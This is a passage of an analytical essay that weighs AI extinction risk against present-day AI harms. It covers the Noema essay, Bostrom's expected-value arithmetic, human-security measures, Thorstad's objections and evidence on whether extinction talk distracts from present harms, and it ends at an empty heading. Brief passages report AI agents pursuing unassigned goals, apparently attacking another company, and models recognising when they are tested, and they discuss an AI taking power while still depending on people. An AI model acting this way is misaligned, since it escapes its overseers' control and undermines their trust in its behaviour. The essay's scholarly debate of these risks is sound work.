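These numbers are judgements that nobody can check against past cases. People who think the risk is high are also more likely to work on AI safety, so estimates from that field may be too high. On the other hand, the Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. That is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress, but it does not show how much a faster pace raises the probability of extinction. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations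 about what future AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it.

### The argument that extinction is implausible

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, based at Google and in Montreal, responded to the 2023 statement. They called extinction caused by AI extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. They objected to making it a global priority, partly because they thought doing so would draw attention away from present harms.

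One species can wipe out another by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment they share. Richards and colleagues' main argument is that none of these applies to AI. People supply AI with its energy, chips and buildings. AI cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. A superintelligent AI would presumably see that it depended on humans and try to preserve them, much as humans need the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Getting there would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step, which the argument calls a "checkpoint". They say the same about giving AI control over weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to do.

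They also compare the case for putting AI catastrophe first to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. If an outcome counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every other concern. They point out that nobody sets priorities that way. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, although a large one could cause extinction.

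The best reply is that an AI that depends on people to run its power stations could still leave them with no say over their future. On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Dependence also restrains only an AI that reasons carefully about its own survival, and it doesn't stop a person from using AI to make a pathogen. Richards and colleagues accept much of this last point, agreeing that AI could play a part in millions of deaths, and say that this is more likely with flawed systems than with superintelligent ones.

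The comparison with Pascal's wager works only if the probability of extinction is tiny. A 5% or even 0.38% chance would be far too large to dismiss this way, though the forecasts are weak, which gives Richards and colleagues reason to doubt the numbers. Asteroids are also a poor comparison, because astronomers can use craters and orbits to estimate how often large ones strike, and no such record exists for AI.

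Events since 2023 have affected the essay's premises unevenly:

- **People will see the danger coming.** This premise has weakened most. OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had probably attacked another company, and models increasingly recognise when they are in a test. But OpenAI did stop the agents, and it paused some of its training, so intervention at a checkpoint is possible.
- **Rogue AI belongs to a speculative future.** This has weakened too, since agents have pursued unassigned goals in real systems without being superintelligent. What they did was still very far from killing anyone.
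- **Researchers do not really believe in the risk, because they keep working on AI.** The AI Impacts survey counts against this, since researchers who gave a median of 5% or 10% were still working in the field. Some leaders of AI companies have also begun to call for a slower pace.
- **AI depends on people physically.** This still holds. Machines do not run the supply chain from mines to data centres, and none of the 2026 incidents brought that closer.

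The essay's case against human extinction by a rogue AI therefore remains fairly strong for the near future. Its case against a lasting loss of control was always weaker, because an AI could take power from people while still needing them as workers. The 2026 incidents have weakened that case further.

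## How does each framing weigh harm now against catastrophe later?

Suppose a government can spend money either to help people whom AI is already harming or to make an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. To choose, it needs evidence about both dangers and a rule for comparing a limited harm that is certain with an enormous one that may never happen. Writers on existential risk usually rank the dangers by expected value. Writers on human security have proposed two other rules, a threshold of severity and a count of the years that people can expect to live in security.

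### Expected value

The best-known calculation comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that at least a billion people could live on Earth at any time during the billion years it may stay habitable. That makes at least 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then have an expected value of at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

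If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same measure saves 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 80 lives. Both calculations use the same probability, so the difference, a factor of more than a million, comes entirely from counting people who do not exist yet.

Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ lives as a conservative figure. If our descendants settled other star systems and lived mostly as conscious software, he estimates there could be at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10³⁰ lives.

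The calculation depends on moral assumptions that Bostrom states: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He calls this the simplest case and says one could relax the assumptions.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to 99% is the greater loss. Parfit thought the step from 99% to everyone was much greater, because it also prevents all the history that would have followed. If only the people alive today count, the first step kills about 7.9 billion people and the second about 80 million more.

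Bostrom derives a rule from the calculation, which he calls "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He presents it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends, and limits it to actions people take out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. That limit matters for present-day harms. The Dutch tax authority, for example, owed compensation to the parents it had wronged, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

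80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* makes a simpler argument for the same priority. The organisation, which advises people on careers that do good, argues that survival should come first because a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems. This works for problems that can wait, but people who die in the meantime will not benefit from a later solution, so the argument still needs a way to compare their loss with the reduction in risk.

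Some reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on counting future people. Bostrom mentions the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. People may also have a duty to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors, and extinction would frustrate many strong wishes of people alive now. These reasons appeal to people who reject calculations based on future lives. But they do not measure how much preventing extinction matters, and Bostrom accepts that moral theories may differ considerably on how much priority it deserves.

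### A threshold of severity

According to *Global Governance and Human Security* (2024), one of the two strands of thinking behind human security was the view that the money spent on the cold war arms race would do more good if spent on fighting poverty and disease. But the concept covers so many threats that critics doubted it could set priorities at all.

Roland Paris (2001), in *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?*, called human security a term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He argued that it gave policymakers little practical help in choosing among competing goals, and proposed keeping it only as a label for a broad category of research. His objection applies to AI. If hunger, crime, pollution and unemployment are all threats to human security, adding algorithmic bias to the list does not help an official with a fixed budget choose among them.

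Human security is also hard to measure because it is so broad. Owen (2003), in *Measuring Human Security*, found that in all six existing methods, the broader the definition of harm, the harder it is to measure anything meaningful. A definition limited to violence is easier to measure but misses the 18 million deaths a year that communicable diseases caused at the time.

In *Challenges and opportunities for defining and measuring human security*, Owen (2004) responded to the charge that the concept was vague by keeping its broad range of causes but including only threats above a threshold of severity. A death in a flood then counts the same as a death from a gunshot, and minor harms are excluded. His definition borrows the "vital core" and the "critical and pervasive" threats from the Commission on Human Security, and keeps all of UNDP's seven categories except community security. The UN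 Digital Library quotes the definition to explain what its subject heading "human security" covers.

The threshold answers part of Paris's objection because it gives a reason to exclude some threats, but it does not rank those that remain. Famine, war and human extinction would all meet the threshold, which alone does not determine how much of one to accept in order to avoid another.

It is also unclear whether a possible AI catastrophe would pass Owen's test. It would certainly be severe and widespread if it happened, but Owen wanted each region's list to reflect the threats that people there actually face, and he wanted local data on them. This suggests leaving out an event that has harmed nobody yet. However, he also criticised researchers who include only threats for which data exist, because human security was supposed to direct attention to dangers that nobody was measuring. His followers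 could therefore argue for including or excluding such a catastrophe.

Shahrbanou Tadjbakhsh (2014), a supporter of the broad version of human security, gave the critics a different reply, accepting that the concept is normative but arguing that defining or delimiting any subject involves political considerations, even when academics do it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a neutral definition. It does less to answer Paris's practical complaint, because officials who accept that priorities are political still have to choose some.

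### Counting secure years

*Rethinking Human Security* (King and Murray 2002) offers the rule that comes closest to answering Paris. It defines human security as the number of years of future life a person can expect to spend outside "generalized poverty". A person is in generalized poverty when they fall below the threshold in any key domain of well-being, however well they are doing in the others.

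They suggested five domains and a very low threshold for each:

- **Income:** $365 a year, in 1985 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries.
- **Health:** a score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Quadriplegia scores about 0.2.
- **Education:** five or six years of schooling.
- **Democracy:** the right to vote in at least one free and fair election that affects some important part of the person's life.
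- **Political freedom:** King and Murray left this threshold open, because existing measures mostly rate governments instead of the security of their citizens.

To calculate the measure, an analyst multiplies the chance that the person will be alive in each future year by the chance that, if alive, they will be above every threshold. Someone with a 90% chance of being alive in ten years, and a 20% chance of being in generalized poverty if alive, gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 secure years for that year. The analyst adds up all the years to get the person's total, and King and Murray average these totals for a whole population.

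This measure covers future deaths as well as future poverty. King and Murray's list of things that could reduce human security runs from crime and disease to economic crises and "hazards from space". An event that would kill everyone now alive therefore lowers the measure in proportion to its probability. Only the harm to people now alive counts, because King and Murray deliberately excluded future generations, mostly for practical reasons. If future births counted without a discount, almost every population would score the same far enough into the future, and forecasting beyond a century or so would probably be impossible.

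The ruin of most parents in the Dutch benefits scandal would barely register under the low thresholds, because they still had schooling, a vote and an income well above $365 a year. King and Murray expected cases like this, and gave the example of Detroit car workers who feel insecure about losing their jobs because they judge themselves by a higher standard than the global one. Of the harms in the earlier sections, the deaths in Gaza and Myanmar would count fully, detention in Xinjiang probably would, and weaker job prospects for young Americans would not. Choosing higher thresholds for richer countries, as Owen's regional approach allows, would include the Dutch families but make comparisons between countries harder.

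The measure also leaves out the deaths of people who would have stayed below a threshold for the rest of their lives, because they have no secure years left to lose. Nobody in the human security tradition would accept that a permanently poor person's life is worth nothing. An analyst who uses the measure needs to count deaths separately or give some value to years in poverty.

### A worked example

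An analyst can compare a present-day harm directly with an extinction risk by using a common unit. The inputs here are invented to show how the calculation works, and the two measures cost the same.

Measure A spares 10 million people five years of insecurity each, for example by stopping an automated system from cutting off their income. It yields 10⁷ × 5 = 5 × 10⁷ secure person-years.

Measure B slightly lowers the risk of an event that would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Each of them has 40 secure years left, so the event would destroy 8 × 10⁹ × 40 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ secure person-years.

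B is worth more than A if it lowers the risk by more than (5 × 10⁷) / (3.2 × 10¹¹), which is about 0.016 percentage points, or one chance in 6,400. The calculation leaves out future generations, so a human security measure does not by itself exclude extinction risk, and with these inputs it can even rank extinction risk first.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Version of the comparison | Cut in risk at which B overtakes A, in percentage points |
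| --- | --- |
| Starting inputs | 0.016 |
| Extinction would come 20 years from now, so each person loses only 20 secure years | 0.031 |
| The same, with each later year worth 3% less than the one before | 0.07 |
| Starting inputs, but each insecure year that A prevents counts ten times | 0.16 |
| Starting inputs, plus the 10¹⁸ future years of life in Bostrom's estimate | 0.000000005 |

King and Murray let users choose the discount rate. They thought future risks should count as much, or nearly as much, as nearer ones, and noted that analysts of health programmes tend to use a rate of 3% or less.

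The first four versions differ by a factor of ten, but including future generations changes the result by a factor of several million. Still, 0.031 percentage points would be a large reduction for one programme to achieve. B would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk of extinction from AI if that risk is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate, or about a hundredth if it is 3%, the AI experts' median. A government could check whether A had worked by looking at the incomes of the people it was meant to help, but nobody could check whether B had lowered the risk by 0.031 points or not at all.

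### How long would the future last?

Even for those who count future people, 10¹⁶ lives may be far too many to expect. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts with the same title as his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. His targets include Bostrom's calculation, and he makes three main objections.

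**The risk is cumulative.** Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives assume that humanity lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries. Surviving that long depends on the risk in every century, but a measure taken now mostly affects the risk in this one. If the risk were the same in every century, it would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. A "tiny" cut in the total risk may therefore require an enormous change in the risk in each century.

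If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, humanity will probably not have a very long future even if it survives this century. When the risk is the same in every century, the number of centuries humanity can expect on average, counting this one, is 1 divided by that risk, so a risk of one in six gives six centuries. With Bostrom's figure of a billion people on Earth at any time, and lives of a hundred years, each century contains a billion lives. The following table shows what reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth under these assumptions.

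| Risk in every century | Expected centuries | Value of the cut, in lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 100 million |

The last row is Bostrom's result. The first is close to the 80 lives for people now alive, and is lower only because Bostrom assumed a smaller population than today's. This creates a difficulty for people who think the danger is great, because a higher risk seems more urgent to reduce but leaves much less future to save if it stays that high. In the same 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for the total risk this century are fairly typical among those who have looked into it.

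The future population may be smaller than in calculations like Bostrom's, which assume that people will fill the space available to them. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many countries, and a richer world may have fewer people than the planet could support.

Supporters of the expected-value argument have a good reply to the second objection, which is that the risk may be high now and then fall for good. Bostrom gives three reasons to expect this. Once people have built self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet could not kill everyone. A technologically mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. It would also have superintelligent advisers to help it foresee dangers.

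These reasons show that the risk could fall, but not that it probably will. It would have to fall as far as the table shows and stay that low for thousands or millions of centuries. The second and third reasons also depend on humanity safely developing very advanced technology, including AI. Space colonies would not protect people from an AI that could follow them there.

The reply to the third objection is that no one can forecast populations that far ahead, and that a chance of a very large future is enough to keep the expected value high. The arithmetic is correct, since even a 1% chance of 10¹⁶ lives adds 10¹⁴ to the total. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the guess about that probability.

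Extinction risk remains important despite Thorstad's objections. If the risk is one in six in every century, halving this century's risk would still be worth about half a billion lives on the assumptions in the table. But the objections remove the guarantee that any reduction in extinction risk, however small, outweighs any ordinary good. Someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe therefore has to show how much a particular measure would lower the risk and at what cost, just as someone who wants to prevent wrongful debts has to show how many families a reform would help.

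### Can a guessed probability decide?

Both calculations need a probability of extinction, which for AI can only be a judgement. Bostrom accepts such a judgement, as he did when he counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk.

He also argues that a risk estimate should account for the chance that the analysis behind it is wrong. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of some catastrophe, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is badly flawed. If it is, the real chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the scientists' figure. A very low estimate may therefore reflect the analysts' confidence more than the size of the danger.

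The same reasoning applies to estimates of what a measure would achieve. An analyst who expects a safety programme to lower the risk by 0.01 points may be wrong, and the programme might even increase it, for instance by speeding up a race between countries. Bostrom recognises a version of this problem when he writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change the total existential risk, "positive or negative", by an amount that matters more than the lives themselves.

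If so, the expected-value rule does not automatically put present-day harms second. If the future holds Bostrom's 10¹⁸ years of life, measure A's direct benefit equals that of cutting extinction risk by one in 20 billion. If sparing 10 million people from insecurity made politics slightly calmer or slightly more hostile, it could easily lower or raise extinction risk by more than that. Nobody can estimate such an effect, so the rule would often be unable to rank A and B.

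King and Murray also rely on forecasts, but they wanted models with a proven record of predicting events, preferably based on long historical records. That standard suits forecasts of disease, poverty and some wars, but no forecast of extinction by AI can meet it. An analyst who insists on it must leave B out of the comparison, which in practice treats the risk as zero. Accepting guesses allows B to be included, but the result then depends on a handful of people's judgements. A middle course is to calculate how much B would have to reduce the risk to overtake A, as in the worked example, and ask whether the programme could plausibly achieve that. Readers can then dispute the guess without rejecting the whole calculation.

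### Should the worst-off come first?

A total of lives or secure years is the same no matter who gets them. In the worked example, a secure year that B saves for a millionaire counts as much as one that A restores to a family with no income. Many people think helping the worse off matters more, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

King and Murray moved partly in this direction by counting a gain only if it brings a person out of generalized poverty or keeps them from falling into it. They argued that a small improvement that lifts someone across the poverty threshold changes their life more than almost any improvement elsewhere on the scale. But they refused to make this priority absolute, and said they would not oppose policies that benefit people above the threshold just because poverty remained.

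The result depends on how much priority the worst-off get. If each insecure year counts ten times as much, B needs to cut risk by 0.16 points instead of 0.016. Absolute priority would make A win even if B were certain to save everyone else's life. Few people would accept that, and it would not clearly help the worst-off, because extinction would kill them too. Giving them priority therefore strengthens the case for reducing present-day harms, but it rules out work on extinction risk only if that work would reduce the risk very little.

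### Ranking harms without probabilities

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) avoid probabilities by ranking only AI harms that have already happened. They call their approach "human-centric" rather than human security, but it has the same starting point. They object that most AI risk assessments use internal audits and checklists to protect the companies that build or use a system, and overlook the people it harms. They cite the Dutch childcare case as one where existing systems for predicting risk failed.

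Their data come from the AIAAIC Repository, an open database of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Human annotators label the type of harm in each incident, and the framework ranks the harms from less to more severe without specifying how much worse one level is than another. Vei and colleagues chose ranks because numerical scores are often arbitrary. They cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database frequently gave the same incident different severity ratings.

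Vei and colleagues then measured how severity is distributed within each type of harm. They adapted the Gini coefficient, which economists usually use to measure income inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same income to nearly 1 when one person has almost all of it. Their version uses ranks and measures whether a type of harm is concentrated in a few severity levels or spread evenly across the scale. Political and physical harms had the highest concentration, so they concluded that these need the most urgent action. They argue that political harms erode public trust and physical harms can threaten lives. The order of the categories stayed the same when they changed the number of annotations, and it was stable when they added errors to the labels.

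These checks make it less likely that the ranking results from careless labelling, but they do not correct for unreported incidents. Concentration is also not the same as the amount of harm, so a category with a few very severe incidents may rank as more urgent than one in which millions of people each suffer a moderate loss.

Ranks are also not enough for an expected-value calculation. An analyst who knows only that a death is worse than a wrongful debt does not know how many wrongful debts are as bad as one death, and so has no value for either harm to multiply by a probability. Vei and colleagues distinguish harms that have occurred from risks, which are possible future harms, and say that responsible governance needs an understanding of both. Their method can help a regulator decide which existing harms to deal with first, but it cannot compare them with an AI catastrophe because the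 database contains no such incident for an annotator to label.

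## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings hold the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI extinction scenarios reduces attention to present-day harms. If it were false, governments and donors would face fewer hard choices between the two kinds of danger. For a long time, people mostly asserted or denied the hypothesis without evidence.

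### Who made the claim

Before ChatGPT was released, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract the public from pressing issues. One said that such stories are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

The claim became prominent in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks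 for AI-generated media, but wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine look responsible for harms that its builders cause. This complaint is separate from the one about distraction, because people could pay as much attention to biased software as before and still blame the wrong party.

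In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, also urged people to focus on today's problems. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* called extinction narratives "fearmongering" and said the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) criticised the *Nature* editorial. Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more certain people must be that it won't happen if they are to ignore it. He thought *Nature* could not possibly have been that certain. His argument supports paying attention to extinction, but it leaves open whether doing so draws attention away from present harms.

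The hypothesis covers at least three different claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Political and press attention:** politicians and journalists spend less time on present harms.
- **Money:** donors, governments and research funders give less to work on present harms.

Researchers have tested only the claim about public concern with experiments.

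### Public concern

The main test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. All three took place in 2024:

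| Study | Date | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the United States |

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on existential risks, one on immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one on the benefits of AI. The fourth group read none. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

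Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they occurred. The table shows how the answers of people who had read extinction headlines differed from those of people who had read none. The values in the last column are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

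| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
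| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They generally did not reduce concern about immediate risks, and in Study 1 they slightly raised it. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, and rated the two as roughly equal in impact.

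In Study 2, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger. The published figures for Study 3 imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, so its results don't rule out a different reaction in Britain.

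The experiments have other limits:

- Participants saw five headlines once, whereas the hypothesis concerns years of coverage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* would be a natural place to look for the effect of longer exposure, since its authors surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but they measured opinions about existential risk and not about present harms.
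- Hoes and Gilardi measured stated opinions, which may not predict what people read, vote for or give money to.
- The participants came from two rich English-speaking countries and from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology but did not represent the whole population.
- People rated each risk separately, so they could give both a high score. Attention is scarce in a way that ratings are not.

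In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The evidence supports this careful wording better than the flat denial in the research article's title.

### Which warnings make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to the problem of scarce attention because it made people choose between messages. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

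Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but reached fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The mental-health result depends heavily on one message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues list mental health among the concerns that can engage the public, but their test supports this much less clearly for mental health than for jobs and children. Jobs have a drawback too, because people in focus groups cared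 about them but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected the danger to politics.

Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a 16-year-old in California had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that a present-day harm did more than the extinction warnings to interest people in regulation, though search data are volatile and follow the news.

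Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They want to prevent catastrophic risks, and they recommend talking about everyday harms because they think this will build support for laws that also guard against catastrophe. If anything, their sympathies would have led them to hope that extinction messages worked. However, they compared the persuasiveness of only 18 messages, a small sample of everything a campaign might say, and did not test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs. Their results bear on the hypothesis indirectly, because a message that engages few people is unlikely to take much public attention away from anything else.

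### Political and press attention

Politicians may respond to extinction warnings even if most voters do not. Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to hear these warnings, so the evidence is what governments did after 2023.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), assessed the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For the argument to hold, such talk would have to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy, shift companies' public statements towards future risks, or lead politicians to write laws for future AI. These effects would then have to draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found the argument "largely unsupported". President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of the largest models. In 2024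 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

These examples show that governments did not forget about present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that there could be some trade-offs.

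They rely on an online analysis from late 2023 that examined five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants to organisations that work on present harms, and the parallel with environmentalism. Its author works in AI governance and disclosed siding more with those who worry about existential risk.

Searches for AI ethics organisations and most present harms held steady or rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. The author tried to separate the effect of the warnings from growing interest in AI generally. A large rise in searches about existential risk was associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected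 both kinds of search, which the author admitted was unrealistic. Gains in Twitter followers are weaker evidence still, since a critic can gain followers by arguing against extinction warnings while the harms the critic works on get no more attention. The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive, as it is unclear whether concern about climate change has distracted governments from air pollution.

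The best example on the other side is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas of this kind can make documented harms less visible.

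American states show a very different pattern. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. They compared the risks in these reports with those in a database of academic research on AI risk.

| Risk | Share of state reports that mention it | Share of research sources that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- |
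| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 0% | 48% |

The state reports do not mention AI pursuing its own goals, so talk of extinction can hardly have crowded out present harms in them. They do treat harms more briefly than benefits in every sector, and the section on farming lists no risks. Hopes for economic growth and better public services seem to be the main distraction from present harms at state level. State committees may also leave weapons and loss of control to the federal government, so their silence on these subjects is weak evidence about the debate in Washington.

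After the 2024 election, the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies, which it called barriers to innovation. These included policies on bias and policies on the most powerful models. People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction lost ground at the same time, which is hard to explain if one concern draws attention away from the other.

There is less evidence about the press. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified Swedish articles by whether they emphasised short-term risk, long-term risk or neither, and found that academics led the debate more than politicians did. This finding does not test for distraction, which would require measuring whether coverage of present harms fell as coverage of extinction rose.

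Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, has since said publicly that he was wrong about both politics and public opinion. He thinks advocates of AI safety and AI ethics have often helped each other's causes, even though they rarely work together. His view deserves some weight because he used to argue the opposite. But nearly all of this evidence predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which made loss of control a much more prominent political subject.

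### Money

Donors give far more to some groups than to others, but this does not show that the better-funded groups took money from the rest. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million in 2024 for work on existential risk. The press reported the gift in 2024, but the donor made it in cryptocurrency in 2021, so the pause letter and extinction warnings of 2023 cannot have caused it.

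Organisations that work on present harms receive much smaller sums. The late-2023 analysis compared some of their grants before and after the warnings:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
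| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

All three rose. But the list includes no new MacArthur grant to DAIR in 2023, after a $1 million grant in 2021. Foundations may also have decided on their 2023 grants before the warnings could influence them. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million to address AI's present harms, without saying over how many years.

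These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they cannot show a slow shift. Detecting one would require a yearly record of both kinds of funding, including government research grants, up to 2025 and 2026, which nobody seems to have published. It would also help to know whether the two sides compete for the same donors. A foundation that has long funded civil rights work is unlikely to move its money to research on superintelligence, but a government agency with a single budget for AI research might.

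Research papers give an indirect view of where that effort goes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports the following counts of papers accepted at leading AI venues:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics papers | 318 (about 5%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and their share stayed roughly the same, while the number of safety papers grew much faster. This is evidence against the idea that safety research has replaced ethics research. At mainstream venues, a category that excludes conferences devoted to ethics, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025, and only 30 of the 3,307 safety and ethics papers at the four machine-learning venues focused on race. A researcher who works on racial bias could reasonably feel crowded out of these venues. But the counts do not show whether ethics researchers switched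 to safety or whether safety mostly attracted people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

*Nature* claims that extinction talk attracts investment. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but found no evidence that extinction talk caused the growth. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers.

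### Do present harms crowd out catastrophe?

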